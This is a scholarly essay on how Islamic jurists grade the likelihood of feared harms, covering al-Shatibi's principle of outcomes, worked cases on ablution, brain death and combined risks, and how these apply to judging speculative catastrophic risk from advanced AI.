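# Grades of likelihood in Islamic legal reasoning about harm, and what they imply for speculative AI risk

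## Why Islamic law has to grade feared harms

Islamic law is the body of rules that Muslim scholars have drawn from the Quran and from the teaching and practice of the Prophet Muhammad. It covers worship, family life, trade, crime and government, and in principle it has a verdict for every human act. Some acts look harmless when performed but may cause harm later. A jurist, meaning a scholar trained to derive verdicts, has to rule on them before knowing whether the harm will come. Forbidding such an act deprives people of whatever good it would have done them, perhaps because of a danger that was never real, while allowing it risks the harm.

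Jurists have written for centuries about how likely a feared harm must be before it can change a ruling. They have published very little on whether the catastrophes that some researchers fear from advanced artificial intelligence reach that level, so anyone who wants an answer has to work much of it out from rules that jurists made for wells, sales and marriages.

### Texts, schools and verdicts

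Muslims generally hold that the revealed law is free of error, but that jurists' understanding of it is human and can be wrong. Jurists reason from the revealed texts, which are the Quran and the Sunna. The Sunna is the record of what the Prophet said, did and approved, and it survives in individual reports called hadith. According to Traversing Tradition's *A Primer on Islamic Legal Theory (Usūl Al-Fiqh)* (2021), legal theorists came to agree on four sources of law: the Quran, the Sunna, the consensus of scholars, and analogy from a known case to a new one. They continued to dispute several others, including appeals to a benefit that no text mentions and the practice of forbidding an act because of what it leads to. A jurist would want both of these tools for judging a new technology with feared effects.

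In the early centuries of Islam, jurists formed schools of law, each with its own method and rulings. Four survive in Sunni Islam (Hanafi, Maliki, Shafi'i and Hanbali), and Shi'i Muslims have their own. The schools can reach opposite rulings on the same act and still accept one another as legitimate. No court or council decides for all of them, so a single Islamic position on AI risk is unlikely.

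A ruling places an act in one of five classes: obligatory, recommended, permitted, disliked or forbidden. Neglecting an obligatory act or committing a forbidden one is a sin. A recommended act earns reward but is optional, and a disliked act is better avoided but carries no punishment. Permitted acts are neutral. A jurist worried about an act with a doubtful outcome can therefore move it from permitted to disliked without forbidding it.

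Jurists also work with legal maxims, short general rules that sum up many rulings and guide new ones. A well-known example is that averting harm comes before securing benefit. Taken literally, it would forbid surgery. In *ضوابط المآل* ("Conditions on Outcomes"), Al-Soswa, a professor of legal theory at King Khalid University in Saudi Arabia, applies the maxim only where the harm outweighs the benefit. Most maxims have similar limits or exceptions, so quoting one seldom settles a case.

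"Benefit" (*maslaha*) and "harm" (*mafsada*) are the good and bad effects that jurists weigh when they judge an act. *The Principle of Considering Ma'alat in Islamic Rules* (Ishak 2018) says that both terms have to reflect God's purposes for people, and that a jurist needs support from the texts before calling something a benefit or a harm. It isn't enough that people like or dislike it. Al-Soswa notes that a lender welcomes interest on a loan as income, but the law forbids it as usury and does not count it as a benefit at all.

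The remaining term, "means" (*dhari'a*), refers to an act, usually permitted in itself, that leads to something else. A jurist who forbids such an act because of what it leads to is "blocking the means". The standard proof text is Quran 6:108, which forbids Muslims to insult the gods of the idolaters, since the idolaters would then insult God. Al-Soswa quotes the 14th-century jurist Ibn al-Qayyim, who read the verse as close to an outright statement that a permissible act becomes forbidden when it causes an impermissible one. In a hadith with a similar point, the Prophet counted cursing one's own parents among the gravest sins. When his listeners asked how anyone could do that, he answered that a man insults another man's father, and the other insults his father in return. The commentator Ibn Battal concluded that an act that leads to something forbidden is itself forbidden, even to a person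 who never intended the result.

### Al-Shatibi's rule of looking to outcomes

Abu Ishaq al-Shatibi, a jurist who lived in Granada and died in 1388, made a general principle out of such cases. Masʿūd (1973), in *Shatibi's Philosophy of Islamic Law*, argues that al-Shatibi treated protecting human good as the law's main objective because legal theory badly needed adapting to the social changes of his time.

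In his major work, *al-Muwafaqat*, al-Shatibi wrote that a jurist does not judge whether an act should be done or avoided until he has looked at what it leads to. An act that the law permits for its benefit may, in a particular case, cause harm that equals or exceeds that benefit, and the jurist then cannot declare it permissible without qualification. Nor can he declare a forbidden act impermissible without qualification if prohibiting it in that case would cause at least as much harm as the prohibition is meant to prevent. Al-Soswa's example of a prohibition loosened in this way is lying, which the Prophet tolerated in war, between spouses and to reconcile people who had quarrelled.

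Al-Shatibi rested the principle partly on the Prophet's own conduct, and *Imam al-Shatibi's Theory of the Higher Objectives and Intents of Islamic Law* (al-Raysuni, 2005) describes several cases. The Prophet spared men in Medina who professed Islam but worked against it, although they deserved death, because he feared people would say that Muhammad kills his companions. He also wanted to rebuild the Kaaba, the sanctuary at Mecca, on its original foundations, but did not because the Meccans had only recently left unbelief and might have taken the demolition badly. In each case, he had good grounds to act, but the harm he feared outweighed them.

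Al-Raysuni adds a story about Ibn Abbas, a cousin of the Prophet and one of the first great jurists. A man asked him whether someone who murders a believer can repent. Ibn Abbas said no, only hellfire awaited him. His companions were astonished, since he had always taught that a murderer can repent. He explained that the man had seemed angry and bent on killing somebody. They looked into it and found that he was right. But when he answered, he had only an estimate of what the man was about to do, based on the man's manner. If that estimate had been wrong, he would have misled the man about God's mercy when the man may have needed to know that he could repent.

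A principle this flexible is easy to abuse, and Ishak asks whether it means that the ends justify the means. His answer separates two stages of a jurist's work, deriving a rule from the texts and applying it to a situation. The jurist considers outcomes in the second stage. Ishak's example is the caliph Umar, who ruled the Muslim community in the years after the Prophet's death. The Quran allows Muslim men to marry Jewish and Christian women. Umar nevertheless told two prominent men, Talha and Hudhayfa, to divorce their non-Muslim wives, because such marriages were leaving Muslim women without husbands and because he doubted that the wives met the Quran's condition of chastity. When someone asked him whether such marriages were now forbidden, he said they were not. A ruling of this sort is therefore an exception tied to a danger, and it loses its basis when the danger passes.

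Few classical authors, before or after al-Shatibi, treated outcomes as a separate topic. Ishak says they covered much of the substance under headings such as blocking the means. Interest in the topic revived in modern times. *Al-Muwafaqat* was first printed in Tunis in 1884, and the Egyptian reformer Muhammad Abduh urged his students to read it, as Masʿūd recounts. In 2012 a European fatwa council adopted a resolution that called it vital to consider outcomes when addressing the problems of Muslim minorities.

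Al-Shatibi's passage requires the harm to equal or exceed the benefit, but it doesn't specify how likely the harm must be. In the text that al-Soswa quotes, the Arabic word linking the act to the harm is *rubbama*, "perhaps". On its own, that would let almost any imaginable disaster call almost any permission into question. The Prophet's cases don't settle how likely the harm must be either, because the reports record what he feared but not how probable he thought it, and later jurists could not claim his insight. Al-Shatibi addresses likelihood elsewhere in the book, where he sorts acts by how often they lead to harm. Al-Soswa's first condition on the whole principle is that the outcome must be certain or preponderantly likely. He argues that if jurists acted on outcomes they merely imagined, they would end up altering God's law, permitting what it forbids and forbidding what it permits.

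Izz al-Din ibn Abd al-Salam, a 13th-century Shafi'i jurist whom al-Soswa quotes at length, thought jurists could not avoid the difficulty by acting only on certainties. He argued that people pursue most of the benefits of this world and the next, and avoid most of the harms, by acting on what seems likely to them, and that these judgements are usually right. He thought only the ignorant would give up benefits that normally arrive for fear that the judgement might for once be false. The law therefore needs grades between proof and fantasy, and jurists came to distinguish four levels of likelihood: certainty, preponderant belief, doubt and remote possibility.

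### Three questions that likelihood can answer

Jurists use the vocabulary of likelihood for more than one purpose, and a standard that suits one purpose may not suit another.

Sometimes a jurist is uncertain about a text. In his foreword to Zysow's *The Economy of Certainty* (2013), Robert Gleave separates the problem of knowing what the Prophet said from the problem of knowing what he meant. Zysow classifies Islamic legal theories by how they answer such doubts. Most accept that a rule can be valid even if the jurist who derived it is only fairly sure of it. A minority, including the literalist Zahiri school, required certainty. Jurists who accepted probability could still vary the standard by subject. Hanafi jurists, for example, asked for better-attested reports when the content was a matter of general concern.

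The uncertainty can also be about a fact, such as whether a person is poor enough to receive alms or whether a witness is reliable. Al-Raysuni treats such findings as part of a jurist's work, since a rule about the poor can't be applied until somebody determines who is poor. Al-Soswa cites the 14th-century judge Ibn Farhun on an heir who finds a record of a debt among a dead relative's papers. The heir did not see the loan made, and the record could be wrong. He may still bring a claim, and even swear an oath on it, because strong belief takes the place of verified knowledge. Judges even decide cases of life and death on testimony, knowing that witnesses sometimes lie.

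The uncertainty that matters for AI risk is mainly about whether an act will lead to harm. A verse may establish that an outcome would be evil, but it rarely establishes whether a particular act will cause it, and nobody can testify to having seen the future. The jurist has to rely on experience of how similar acts have turned out and on knowledge of the people and circumstances involved. In a passage that al-Raysuni quotes, al-Shatibi wrote that deriving rules from texts requires Arabic, whereas weighing benefits and harms apart from particular texts requires only a thorough grasp of the law's objectives. Modern writers would add technical knowledge. Al-Soswa insists that the jurist study the situation as it is and not as he would like it to be, and Ishak recommends that jurists and specialists in the relevant field reach such rulings together.

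A jurist can be certain that Islam forbids murder and have no idea whether a stranger buying a knife intends to commit one. Certainty about the rule doesn't help the jurist predict what the stranger will do. The same applies to AI. Hardly any jurist would dispute that Islamic law counts human extinction as a harm. The harder question is how likely the act being judged is to cause it, and a ruling based on that danger would depend on the answer.

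### What counts as catastrophic AI harm

Catastrophic AI harm here means mass death, human extinction or permanent loss of human control, caused by advanced AI. Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or shut down the systems that make the important decisions, whether or not anyone has died.

AI already causes more ordinary harms. Criminals use it to defraud people and to make deepfakes, which are recordings or images that falsely show real people saying or doing things. These cases are comparatively simple for a jurist. Fraud and slander are forbidden whatever tool the offender uses. The harms have happened many times, to victims who can describe them, so a jurist assessing whether a product lends itself to fraud can ask how often people have used it that way. Much of the injury also has some remedy, since a thief can repay the money and a court can clear a name.

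AI has never caused a catastrophe on the scale defined above, so there is no such record from which to estimate its frequency. The case for expecting one has to rest on arguments about how the systems work and on smaller incidents that might be evidence of the same danger. There would also be no remedy. A jurist who wrongly permits a fraudulent scheme can revise the ruling after the first complaints, but after extinction nobody would be left to revise it. The evidence is weaker without a record, but a mistake would also do far more harm because it could not be corrected.

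The cases also differ in intention. The Quran (9:107) condemned a mosque that the Prophet's opponents had built to divide the Muslims, and al-Soswa points out that it did so before any division had occurred, because the builders' purpose was known. A fraudster's purpose can likewise be grounds for condemning an act before it does harm. AI developers generally do not want to kill or disempower anyone. On Ibn Battal's reading of the hadith about parents, that would not clear them if their work does have those results. But without a harmful purpose, the jurist lacks the easiest ground for condemning an act in advance, and the case depends much more on likelihood.

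A jurist also has to decide which act to judge, because the five verdicts apply to things people do, not to AI itself. Training a more capable model, releasing it, investing in the company that built it, and asking it to draft a letter are separate acts. Drafting a letter is much further removed from any catastrophe than training the next model, and a jurist could forbid the training without forbidding the use of a chatbot for letters.

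## The four grades and the evidence that moves a claim between them

Textbooks of legal theory, the discipline in which Muslim scholars study how to derive rulings, give the standard definitions of the four grades. A grade describes how likely a claim looks to the person weighing it, so two people with different evidence can put the same claim in different grades without either being careless.

### Definitions from legal theory

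Al Mughira, in *حجية الظن* ("The Authority of Probable Belief"), collects definitions of the grades from the classical textbooks. The grades depend on how many possibilities a person still admits and how strong each one looks. Suppose a traveller who needs water comes to a well. If he looks down and sees water, he admits only one possibility and is certain. If he has not looked yet but finds fresh animal tracks leading to the rim, he thinks there is probably water but admits that the well may be dry. He then has belief (*zann*) that there is water, and the less likely alternative, that the well is dry, is a remote possibility. Stronger signs would make his belief preponderant. If nothing favours either answer, he is in doubt.

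Some theorists held that certainty requires that no contrary possibility exist, while others required only that no evidence support one. On the stricter view, a traveller who saw water in a well an hour ago is no longer certain it is there, because the well might have drained since. On the looser view, he is still certain unless something suggests that it did. In practical matters, something usually counts as certain if experience shows that it always happens, so a person can be certain that a mountain is stone without drilling into it.

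The minority who demanded certainty in law argued from scripture. Ibn Hazm, an 11th-century Zahiri, cited the Quran's statement that *zann* is no substitute for truth and a hadith that calls it the most untruthful kind of speech. Part of the difficulty is that *zann* can mean doubt, likely belief or even certainty in Arabic. Al Mughira replies that the texts against *zann* concern matters in which the law requires knowledge. He also points to Quran 2:230, which uses the same word when it allows certain divorced couples to remarry if they think they will keep within God's limits, something no couple could be certain of.

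Fakhr al-Din al-Razi, a theorist who died in 1210, faced a related objection that the law cannot be called knowledge when so much of it rests on likely belief. He answered in *al-Mahsul* that a jurist who judges something more likely than not is certain of his duty to act on that judgment, even though he is unsure of the fact. Al-Imbabi (2023), in *العمل بالظن وتطبيقاته* ("Acting on Probable Belief and Its Applications"), quotes the Hanbali theorist al-Tufi, who wrote that the law ties acts of worship to what people believe likely, even when the belief is wrong. So a person who acts on good evidence and turns out to be mistaken has still met the legal requirement.

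### The percentage gloss

Modern teachers often put numbers on the scale. Al-Haj, in *QWD023 Coherence of Sharia*, a lecture on legal maxims, puts remote possibility at 1 to 49%, doubt at 50% and belief at 51 to 99%. He places certainty at both ends, since a person can be certain that a claim is false (0%) or true (100%). *Certainty Is Not Challenged By Doubt*, a chapter from a Shi'i introduction to legal maxims, has nearly the same figures and adds that a belief deserves more weight the closer it is to certainty.

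| Grade | Definition in legal theory | Percentage gloss |
|---|---|---|
| Certainty (*yaqin*) | The person admits only one possibility | 100% |
| Belief (*zann*), including preponderant belief (*ghalabat al-zann*) | The person admits two possibilities and finds this one stronger | 51 to 99% |
| Doubt (*shakk*) | The person admits two possibilities and finds neither stronger | 50% |
| Remote possibility (*wahm*) | The weaker of two possibilities | Below 50% |

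The numbers are a teaching aid that helps students remember the order of the grades. The definitions that Al Mughira collects contain no percentages, and they rank two possibilities against each other without measuring either. Taken literally, the numbers leave no place for a belief of 99.5%, and they class a 49% chance of death as a remote possibility, though no patient would think of it as remote.

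A more serious problem is that the gloss gives the same figure to ignorance and to well-supported estimates. Someone who knows nothing about a well is by definition in doubt about whether it has water, because neither answer looks stronger to him, so the gloss puts him at 50%. Someone who has visited the well a hundred times and found water on fifty of those visits is also at 50%, but he has evidence for that figure, and one more visit would hardly change it. If the first person reports "50%", a listener may mistake it for a measurement.

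Al-Haj warns that the scale doesn't settle every case. The general rule is to disregard remote possibilities, but he says jurists sometimes give weight to doubt and sometimes to less than doubt, so a percentage alone doesn't determine how a jurist should rule.

### Words that jurists use in more than one sense

The table puts belief and preponderant belief in the same row because scholars disagree about how far they differ. In the definitions that Al Mughira cites, preponderant belief is a kind of belief in which one side has gained extra strength over the other. This distinction makes sense only if beliefs come in degrees, as most theorists thought. An entry on doubt in the Arabic Lexicon, an online collection of Arabic dictionaries, distinguishes the two more sharply. It says that a person has belief when one side becomes more likely, and preponderant belief, which ranks with certainty,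 when he then discards the other side altogether.

These definitions lead to different thresholds. Suppose a merchant thinks it 60% likely that a ship will arrive on time. He believes that it will, but he would be foolish to discard the thought of a delay, so he does not yet have preponderant belief under the dictionary's definition. He might have it under the definition that requires only extra strength. Neither definition specifies how far above half the stronger side must be. Translating preponderant belief as "more likely than not" is the most permissive reading, while "practically certain" is much more demanding.

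"Doubt" is more confusing, because theorists and practising jurists use it differently. Theorists use it for an even balance between possibilities. Al Mughira reports that jurists often use it for any wavering between possibilities, whether or not one is likelier. In that sense, a belief held with 90% confidence is still a doubt. Some careful scholars deny that jurists always speak this way, since many of the jurists' rulings do separate doubt from belief. Theorists also reserve "certainty" for firm conviction, while jurists may apply it to any belief that outweighs its opposite.

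When a jurist writes that a doubtful harm does not change a ruling, he may mean a harm that is as likely as not, or any unproven harm. The second reading would exclude nearly every prediction, including those that most jurists act on. His examples are usually a better guide to his meaning than the word he chose.

### What raises a claim to preponderant belief

Al Mughira's first condition for acting on a belief is that it arise from an indicator, a sign that makes the claim likely without proving it. Strong feeling alone does not meet this condition. His model is the Quran's story of Joseph. Joseph's brothers tell their father, Jacob, that a wolf has eaten Joseph, and show him the boy's bloodstained shirt. Jacob notices that the shirt is not torn and concludes that they are lying. Later in the story, a woman accuses Joseph of assaulting her, and a member of her household suggests looking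 at where his shirt is torn. A tear at the front would support her account, and a tear at the back would suggest that she had chased him. In both cases, the shirt makes one account much more likely than the other without proving it beyond dispute.

Ibn al-Qayyim listed several sources of belief: the presumption that things continue as they were, a regular pattern in events or simply their frequency, the word of a witness, and what he called the witness of circumstances, meaning a situation that is evidence in itself, like the untorn shirt shown to Jacob. His teacher Ibn Taymiyya thought that a belief deserved no attention unless it had an indicator from the law or from custom. Custom here includes the ordinary course of events as well as social habit. The fact that unrefrigerated meat spoils in summer is an indicator from custom, and a cook can act on it without testing each piece.

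The 11th-century theologian al-Baqillani, by contrast, held that an indicator does not lead to a belief in the way that a proof leads to knowledge. A belief simply occurs to a person who considers the indicator, and people who say that the indicator "leads" to it are speaking loosely. This view appalled later theorists. Al-Juwayni, who admired al-Baqillani, called it a tremendous lapse and wrote that he would have hidden it if he could, to protect the man's reputation. Ibn Taymiyya traced it to al-Baqillani's doctrine that every qualified jurist is right in his own reasoning. In his foreword to Zysow, Gleave calls that doctrine infallibilism and notes that it had practical appeal because, as juristic opinions multiplied, it let scholars accept many of them at once.

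Infallibilism is easier to defend for rulings than for predictions. If God has not fixed one right answer to a legal question, two jurists could disagree about it without either being wrong. But a prediction that a ship will arrive on time is either right or wrong. If al-Baqillani's account extended to predictions, a nervous merchant's fear of shipwreck would count as much as an experienced sailor's forecast. Here Ibn Taymiyya seems right to reply that everyone knows from ordinary life that some beliefs have better evidence than others.

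Repeated experience is often the best evidence about what an act leads to, though its value depends on how similar the cases are. A sailor who has crossed a strait a hundred times in spring knows a good deal about the next spring crossing but less about a winter one. For matters outside common experience, people rely on experts, whom jurists usually require to be competent in the subject and trustworthy.

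Outside court, the word of one trustworthy person can be enough. In Al-Haj's examples, people act when such a person says that a dog has licked a dish or that the time for prayer has begun, and they rely on the caller to prayer every day without checking the sun. A court normally requires more, such as two witnesses to the sale of land, because its judgement takes something from one person and gives it to another.

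A judge may also have to reject evidence that any sensible person would find convincing. Al-Qarafi, a 13th-century Maliki jurist, imagined a thousand devout Jews or Christians testifying to a debt of a single copper coin. He admitted that a judge would strongly believe them, but he would not award the coin because, in his view, the law had not made their testimony an indicator. Modern jurists have faced a similar problem with DNA. *AI, Brain Death Detection, and Islamic Law* (Ahmad 2026) describes a 2002 resolution on paternity tests by the Islamic Fiqh Council of the Muslim World League. The council accepted that DNA tests give certain or nearly certain results, but it wanted them to support the established methods of proof rather than replace them.

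Al-Qarafi thought that every kind of indicator needs specific approval from the revealed texts. Others thought it enough that an indicator produces belief and no text excludes it. Al Mughira requires specific approval in matters of worship, since people may not invent their own ways of worshipping God, but not in dealings between people. Under his position, jurists could accept new kinds of evidence about worldly harms, such as accident statistics or laboratory tests, whereas al-Qarafi's position would require them to find approval for each kind in the texts first.

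Jurists do not always accept preponderant belief, even when its source is sound. Hanbali jurists, for example, disagreed about selling grape juice to someone who will make wine from it. According to al-Haj, most of them forbade the sale only if the seller knew what the buyer would do. Ibn Taymiyya thought preponderant belief was enough. He pointed out that his colleagues already forbade a landlord to let property when he had a preponderant belief that the tenant would use it for something forbidden, and he saw no reason to treat a sale differently from a lease.

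Jurists also disagreed about whether people may act on a likely belief when they could find out for certain. Some allowed it only when certainty was impossible to reach or would take great hardship. Al Mughira rejects this condition, citing among other cases the Prophet's son-in-law Ali, who was embarrassed to ask the Prophet about bodily purity. Ali sent another man to ask and relied on the answer, although he could have gone himself. Al Mughira still forbids people to ignore decisive evidence already at hand, or to settle for likelihood where the law demands knowledge.

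### A sick person who fears washing

Muslims wash before prayer, but the Quran (5:6) lets people who are ill or have no water wipe their face and hands with clean earth instead. A jurist therefore has to decide when a sick person's fear that water will harm them is well founded enough to justify the substitute. *Applied Models to work with Predominance of Presumption in Islamic Jurisprudence* (Al-Gharaybeh and Al-Faouri, 2019) includes purity and medical questions among the fields in which jurists act on preponderant belief. For a woman with a fever, the rules on evidence work roughly as follows.

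She wakes with a feeling that washing will make her worse. She has never had this illness before, nobody has warned her about water, and she can't say what prompted the thought. The harm is conceivable, but she has no indicator of it, so it is a remote possibility and she should wash. Even intense fear would not change the grade, because her anxiety is not evidence of what water does to a fever.

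Suppose instead that she has washed twice since falling ill, and her temperature rose after one wash and fell after the other. She now has evidence on both sides and can't tell which is stronger. The theorists call this doubt. Before she fell ill, she was certainly obliged to wash, and jurists have a maxim that doubt does not remove certainty, so the obligation stands.

Over the next week she washes with water on five mornings, and each time her temperature rises within two hours. On the other two mornings the water has run out, so she uses earth, and her temperature stays level. The pattern is now an indicator from repeated experience. The mornings without water matter because otherwise she couldn't rule out that her fever rises every morning whatever she does. Seven days is a small sample and she could still be wrong, but harm from washing is now clearly more likely than no harm. She has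 preponderant belief and may use earth.

A doctor's word can take her to the same grade much faster. If a competent and honest doctor examines her on the first day and says that washing is likely to worsen her illness, she can act on it at once, because the doctor has seen how the condition develops in other patients. Expert testimony can also lower a grade. The doctor might explain that her temperature rises every morning because her medicine wears off overnight, and that on the two mornings without water she had taken a late dose. This would explain her week of observations better, and she would no longer have grounds to believe that water harms her.

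She doesn't have to wait for certainty. She could perhaps reach practical certainty if every patient with her condition who washed had become worse, but the law doesn't require her to collect such a record. She also doesn't have to repeat her prayers if a later test shows that water would not have harmed her, because on al-Tufi's principle her duty depended on what she had good reason to believe at the time.

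Al Mughira gives a rule for conflicting evidence in legal questions that extends naturally to doctors who disagree, though he does not discuss them. The jurist follows the stronger evidence. If the two sides are equal, the jurist suspends judgement and looks for something that makes one side stronger. The reason, Ibn Abd al-Salam explained, is that when the evidence is equal in every respect, the belief on which a ruling would rest no longer exists.

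The patient would therefore compare the doctors. One may specialise in her illness, or may have examined her while the other only heard a description. One may give reasons that the other can't answer. A third opinion could help, unless the third doctor only repeats what the first one told him. If she finds no reason to prefer either doctor, she is back in doubt, even though she now has two expert opinions. She would then have to wash, although some jurists would accept less proof if she risked death rather than a few more days of fever.

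### Brain death

The current dispute over brain death raises the question of whether preponderant belief suffices when a life is at stake. A patient's brain can irreversibly stop working while a ventilator supplies oxygen and the heart keeps beating. If the patient is dead, surgeons may be able to take the organs to save other people, but taking a vital organ from a living patient is killing.

Ahmad, a computer scientist, describes three positions among Muslim scholars. Some accept brain death as death. In the 1980s the Islamic Organisation of Medical Sciences and the Islamic Fiqh Academy of the Organisation of Islamic Cooperation passed resolutions broadly supporting this view, and the Fiqh Council of North America reached a similar conclusion in 2018, subject to clinical safeguards. Other scholars hold that a person with a beating heart is alive. A third group declines to rule, because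 death is the soul's departure and, according to the Quran (17:85), people have been given little knowledge of the soul.

Much of this disagreement is about what death is. A scholar who defines death by the heartbeat can be certain that the brain has been destroyed and still say that the patient is alive, so better evidence about the brain wouldn't change his mind. Likelihood matters to those who define death by the irreversible failure of the brain and want to know how sure doctors must be that it has occurred.

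Ahmad argues that doctors must be very sure of brain death before they diagnose it. He appeals to the principle of precaution, under which an unresolved doubt about a life requires the more protective conclusion. Doctors therefore have to exclude the possibility of remaining life, not just find brain death probable. He sees this reasoning behind a rule in Saudi Arabia, where doctors must record the brain's electrical activity before making the diagnosis. The committee responsible for brain death requires this even though an ordinary clinical examination could perhaps give doctors preponderant belief.

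Ahmad then imagines an AI system that monitors such a patient and reports an 87% probability that the brain has irreversibly lost its integrating function and a 13% probability that some activity remains. He reports that researchers are increasingly evaluating tools of this kind, built for patients with other disorders of consciousness, for use in confirming brain death. In the percentage gloss, 87% is comfortably within preponderant belief, and a patient deciding whether to wash could act on much less. But Ahmad ranks the score above doubt and below the clear proof that Islamic law demands for facts with grave consequences. He also thinks that doctors might have settled a vague unease through professional judgement, but once the system has logged a 13% chance that the patient retains some awareness, someone has to justify setting it aside.

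This is in tension with Ahmad's description of remote possibility as mere conjecture with no legal effect, since 13% is a remote possibility on the percentage gloss. His position is consistent only if "remote possibility" means a conjecture with no support, rather than any chance below half. The 13% is supported by measurements of this patient's brain. An observer who knew nothing about the patient and said only that machines can be wrong would be raising a possibility without an indicator. The percentage gloss can't distinguish these cases because it sorts possibilities by size and not by what supports them.

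Jurists have not always protected a possible life so strictly. Al-Haj discusses the case of a woman who dies while pregnant. The dominant Hanbali view forbade cutting her open to save the child, because the sanctity of her body was certain while the child's life was only conjecture. Many other scholars allowed the operation, and al-Haj, himself a Hanbali, admits to being uncomfortable with his school's answer. He points out that these jurists were thinking of a crude operation with a knife. They also had poor means of telling whether the child was alive, whereas an ultrasound scan can now show a heartbeat within minutes. A jurist today could apply the same rule and reach the opposite verdict, because the child's life would no longer be conjecture.

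### Four unlikely routes to one harm

The grades are harder to apply when a harm can come about in more than one way, as most harms can. Suppose washing could injure a frail patient in four independent ways. She might catch a chill, slip on the wet floor, get water into a wound or react badly to damp dressings, and each has a 20% chance of happening.

Each injury taken separately is a remote possibility, and she has an 80% chance of escaping it. Because the routes are independent, her chance of escaping all four is 0.8⁴, or about 41%, so the chance that at least one of them injures her is about 59%. A jurist who asks about each injury in turn will find four remote possibilities and tell her to wash. Another jurist who agrees on all the facts but asks whether washing will injure her will find injury likelier than not, and on the permissive reading of preponderant belief, he may tell her to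 use earth.

This result assumes that the routes are independent. If a single weakness lay behind all four, so that she would suffer either every injury or none, the total chance of harm would stay at 20%. If no two injuries could happen together, it would be 80%. The same four estimates can therefore put the chance of harm well below or well above half.

A similar problem arises when a harm requires several steps. Suppose a harm occurs only if four things happen in turn, and each is 80% likely once the one before it has happened. Each step is then a matter of belief, perhaps of preponderant belief. But the chance that all four happen is again about 41%, so the harm is a remote possibility. Someone who checks the steps one at a time and finds each likely may wrongly conclude that the harm is likely too.

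The classical definitions don't specify which description of a harm to grade. A good argument for grading the combined harm is that the jurist is ruling on the act of washing, and the patient cares whether washing will injure her, not whether the cause will be a chill or a fall. If jurists graded every route separately, anyone could make a likely harm seem unlikely by splitting it into enough specific routes.

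But adding up routes can also be abused. Someone who wanted to forbid washing could think of forty independent ways it might go wrong and assign each a 2% chance. The chance of at least one happening would then be about 55%, even if he had invented all forty figures. The requirement of an indicator limits this abuse, because each route needs some evidence behind it before its probability can count towards the total.

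## Al-Shatibi's sorting of acts by how often they lead to harm

The four grades describe how strongly a person believes something. Al-Shatibi also asks how often acts of a certain kind lead to injury. He does so in *al-Muwafaqat*, which Imran Ahsan Khan Nyazee translated into English as *The Reconciliation of the Fundamentals of Islamic Law*. The passage is in the book's discussion of aims, which covers God's aims in the law and then people's aims when they act under it. The fifth question on people's aims is about someone who does a permitted thing to gain a benefit or avoid a harm, and hurts other people by doing it.

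Al-Shatibi considers likelihood last, after asking whether the person acting meant to hurt anyone, whether the harm falls on the public or on particular people, and whether the person would suffer if somebody stopped him. The answers give eight kinds of act.

| What the act does | Example | Ruling |
|---|---|---|
| Harms nobody else | | Permitted |
| Harms others, as the person intends | Cutting prices partly to hurt someone | Forbidden if he could gain the same benefit harmlessly |
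| Harms the public, unintentionally | Refusing to sell land that people need for a mosque | Forbidden if others can make good his loss |
| Harms particular people, but he needs to do it | Buying food that others will then lack | Permitted |
| Always harms particular people, and he does not need to do it | Digging a well behind a door in the dark | Forbidden |
| Rarely harms them | Digging a well where people seldom fall in | Permitted |
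| Usually harms them | Selling weapons to an enemy, or grapes to a winemaker | Disputed, but al-Shatibi leans towards forbidding it |
| Often harms them, but not usually | Selling on credit and buying back for less cash | Disputed: Malik forbade it, al-Shafi'i did not |

### The questions that come before likelihood

A trader who lowers his prices to make a living, and also to hurt someone, has one lawful aim and one sinful one. Al-Shatibi compares this to praying in a house that the worshipper has seized from its owner, where jurists disagree about whether the seizure invalidates the prayer. He asks whether the trader could get the same benefit in a way that hurts nobody. If so, the trader must choose that way, because his only reason to prefer the harmful one is the harm itself. If not, his malice alone doesn't make the price cut forbidden, but he has to rid himself of the wish to hurt.

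When nobody intends harm, al-Shatibi separates harm to the public from harm to particular people. In his examples of public harm, traders ride out to buy a caravan's goods before they reach the market, a townsman handles a nomad's sales for him, which can keep prices high, and an owner refuses to sell a house or field that people need for a congregational mosque. Al-Shatibi gives the public priority if the person can be compensated for being stopped, but gives the person's right priority if stopping him would cause him irreparable harm. The owner of the field therefore has to sell, because the people who want the mosque can pay him for it.

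Part of his evidence is a rule about craftsmen. A tailor or dyer holds his customers' cloth on trust, and the law ordinarily presumes that such a person is honest. The early Muslims nevertheless agreed to make craftsmen pay for goods lost in their care. Al-Shatibi treats this as a case where the public's interest outweighed that of a particular group.

Someone who needs to act sometimes cannot avoid harming particular people. A man may buy the last food in a market knowing that others will go without. Al-Shatibi quotes the Maliki jurist al-Dawudi on a harder case, in which a ruler imposes an unjust levy and one man has a way to escape it. Al-Dawudi said the man was allowed to escape. His questioner then asked what would happen if the ruler had demanded a fixed sum from the whole town, so that the man's neighbours would have to make up his share. Al-Dawudi gave the same answer, although he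 knew that the earlier jurist Sahnun had held the contrary opinion. He thought that nobody has to submit to an injustice for fear that it will fall on someone else.

The neighbours' loss in this case is certain, but al-Shatibi still permits the act. He adds that a person may give up his right out of generosity, and he praises the Ash'aris, a tribe who pooled their food in one cloth when it ran short and divided it equally. But he treats such generosity as a virtue and doesn't require it of everyone.

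Al-Shatibi therefore considers likelihood only when nobody intends harm, the victims are particular people, and the person could give up the act without suffering for it.

### Certain, rare and preponderant harm

Al-Shatibi's example of certain harm is a well dug just behind the door of a house, in the dark, so that whoever comes in will fall in. He means certainty in the ordinary course of events. Someone might step over the hole, but no sensible person would count on it.

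The digger may want only water, which is a lawful aim. But he knows that people will be hurt, and he would lose nothing by digging elsewhere. Al-Shatibi concludes that the digger has either failed to take the care the law demands or wants the injury, and both are forbidden. He is liable for the lives and property lost, but he does not count as having intended the harm unless someone establishes that he did.

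Al-Shatibi permits digging a well where people seldom fall in, because ordinary life contains no benefit entirely free of harm. If a small chance of injury were enough to forbid an act, hardly anything would remain lawful. The law therefore goes by what usually happens, an idea that other jurists put into the maxim that the rare carries no ruling. Someone who knows about the rare harm and digs anyway is not careless either.

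He supports this with the rule that judges may rely on witnesses even when a life is at stake. A court that relies on testimony for long enough will probably execute an innocent person. The law accepts that risk because testimony is usually sound and courts can't work without it. So al-Shatibi must have thought that some serious harms may be ignored when they are rare, although he doesn't discuss here whether some might be too large to ignore.

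Preponderant harm is more contentious. Someone who sells weapons to an enemy at war, or grapes to a winemaker, can expect the buyer to use them for fighting or winemaking. Yet the sale is permitted in itself, and the buyer might do something else. Al-Shatibi thinks the stronger view is to treat likely harm much like known harm, since jurists already act on preponderant belief in other practical matters. He also argues that such a seller is helping someone do wrong, which the Quran forbids.

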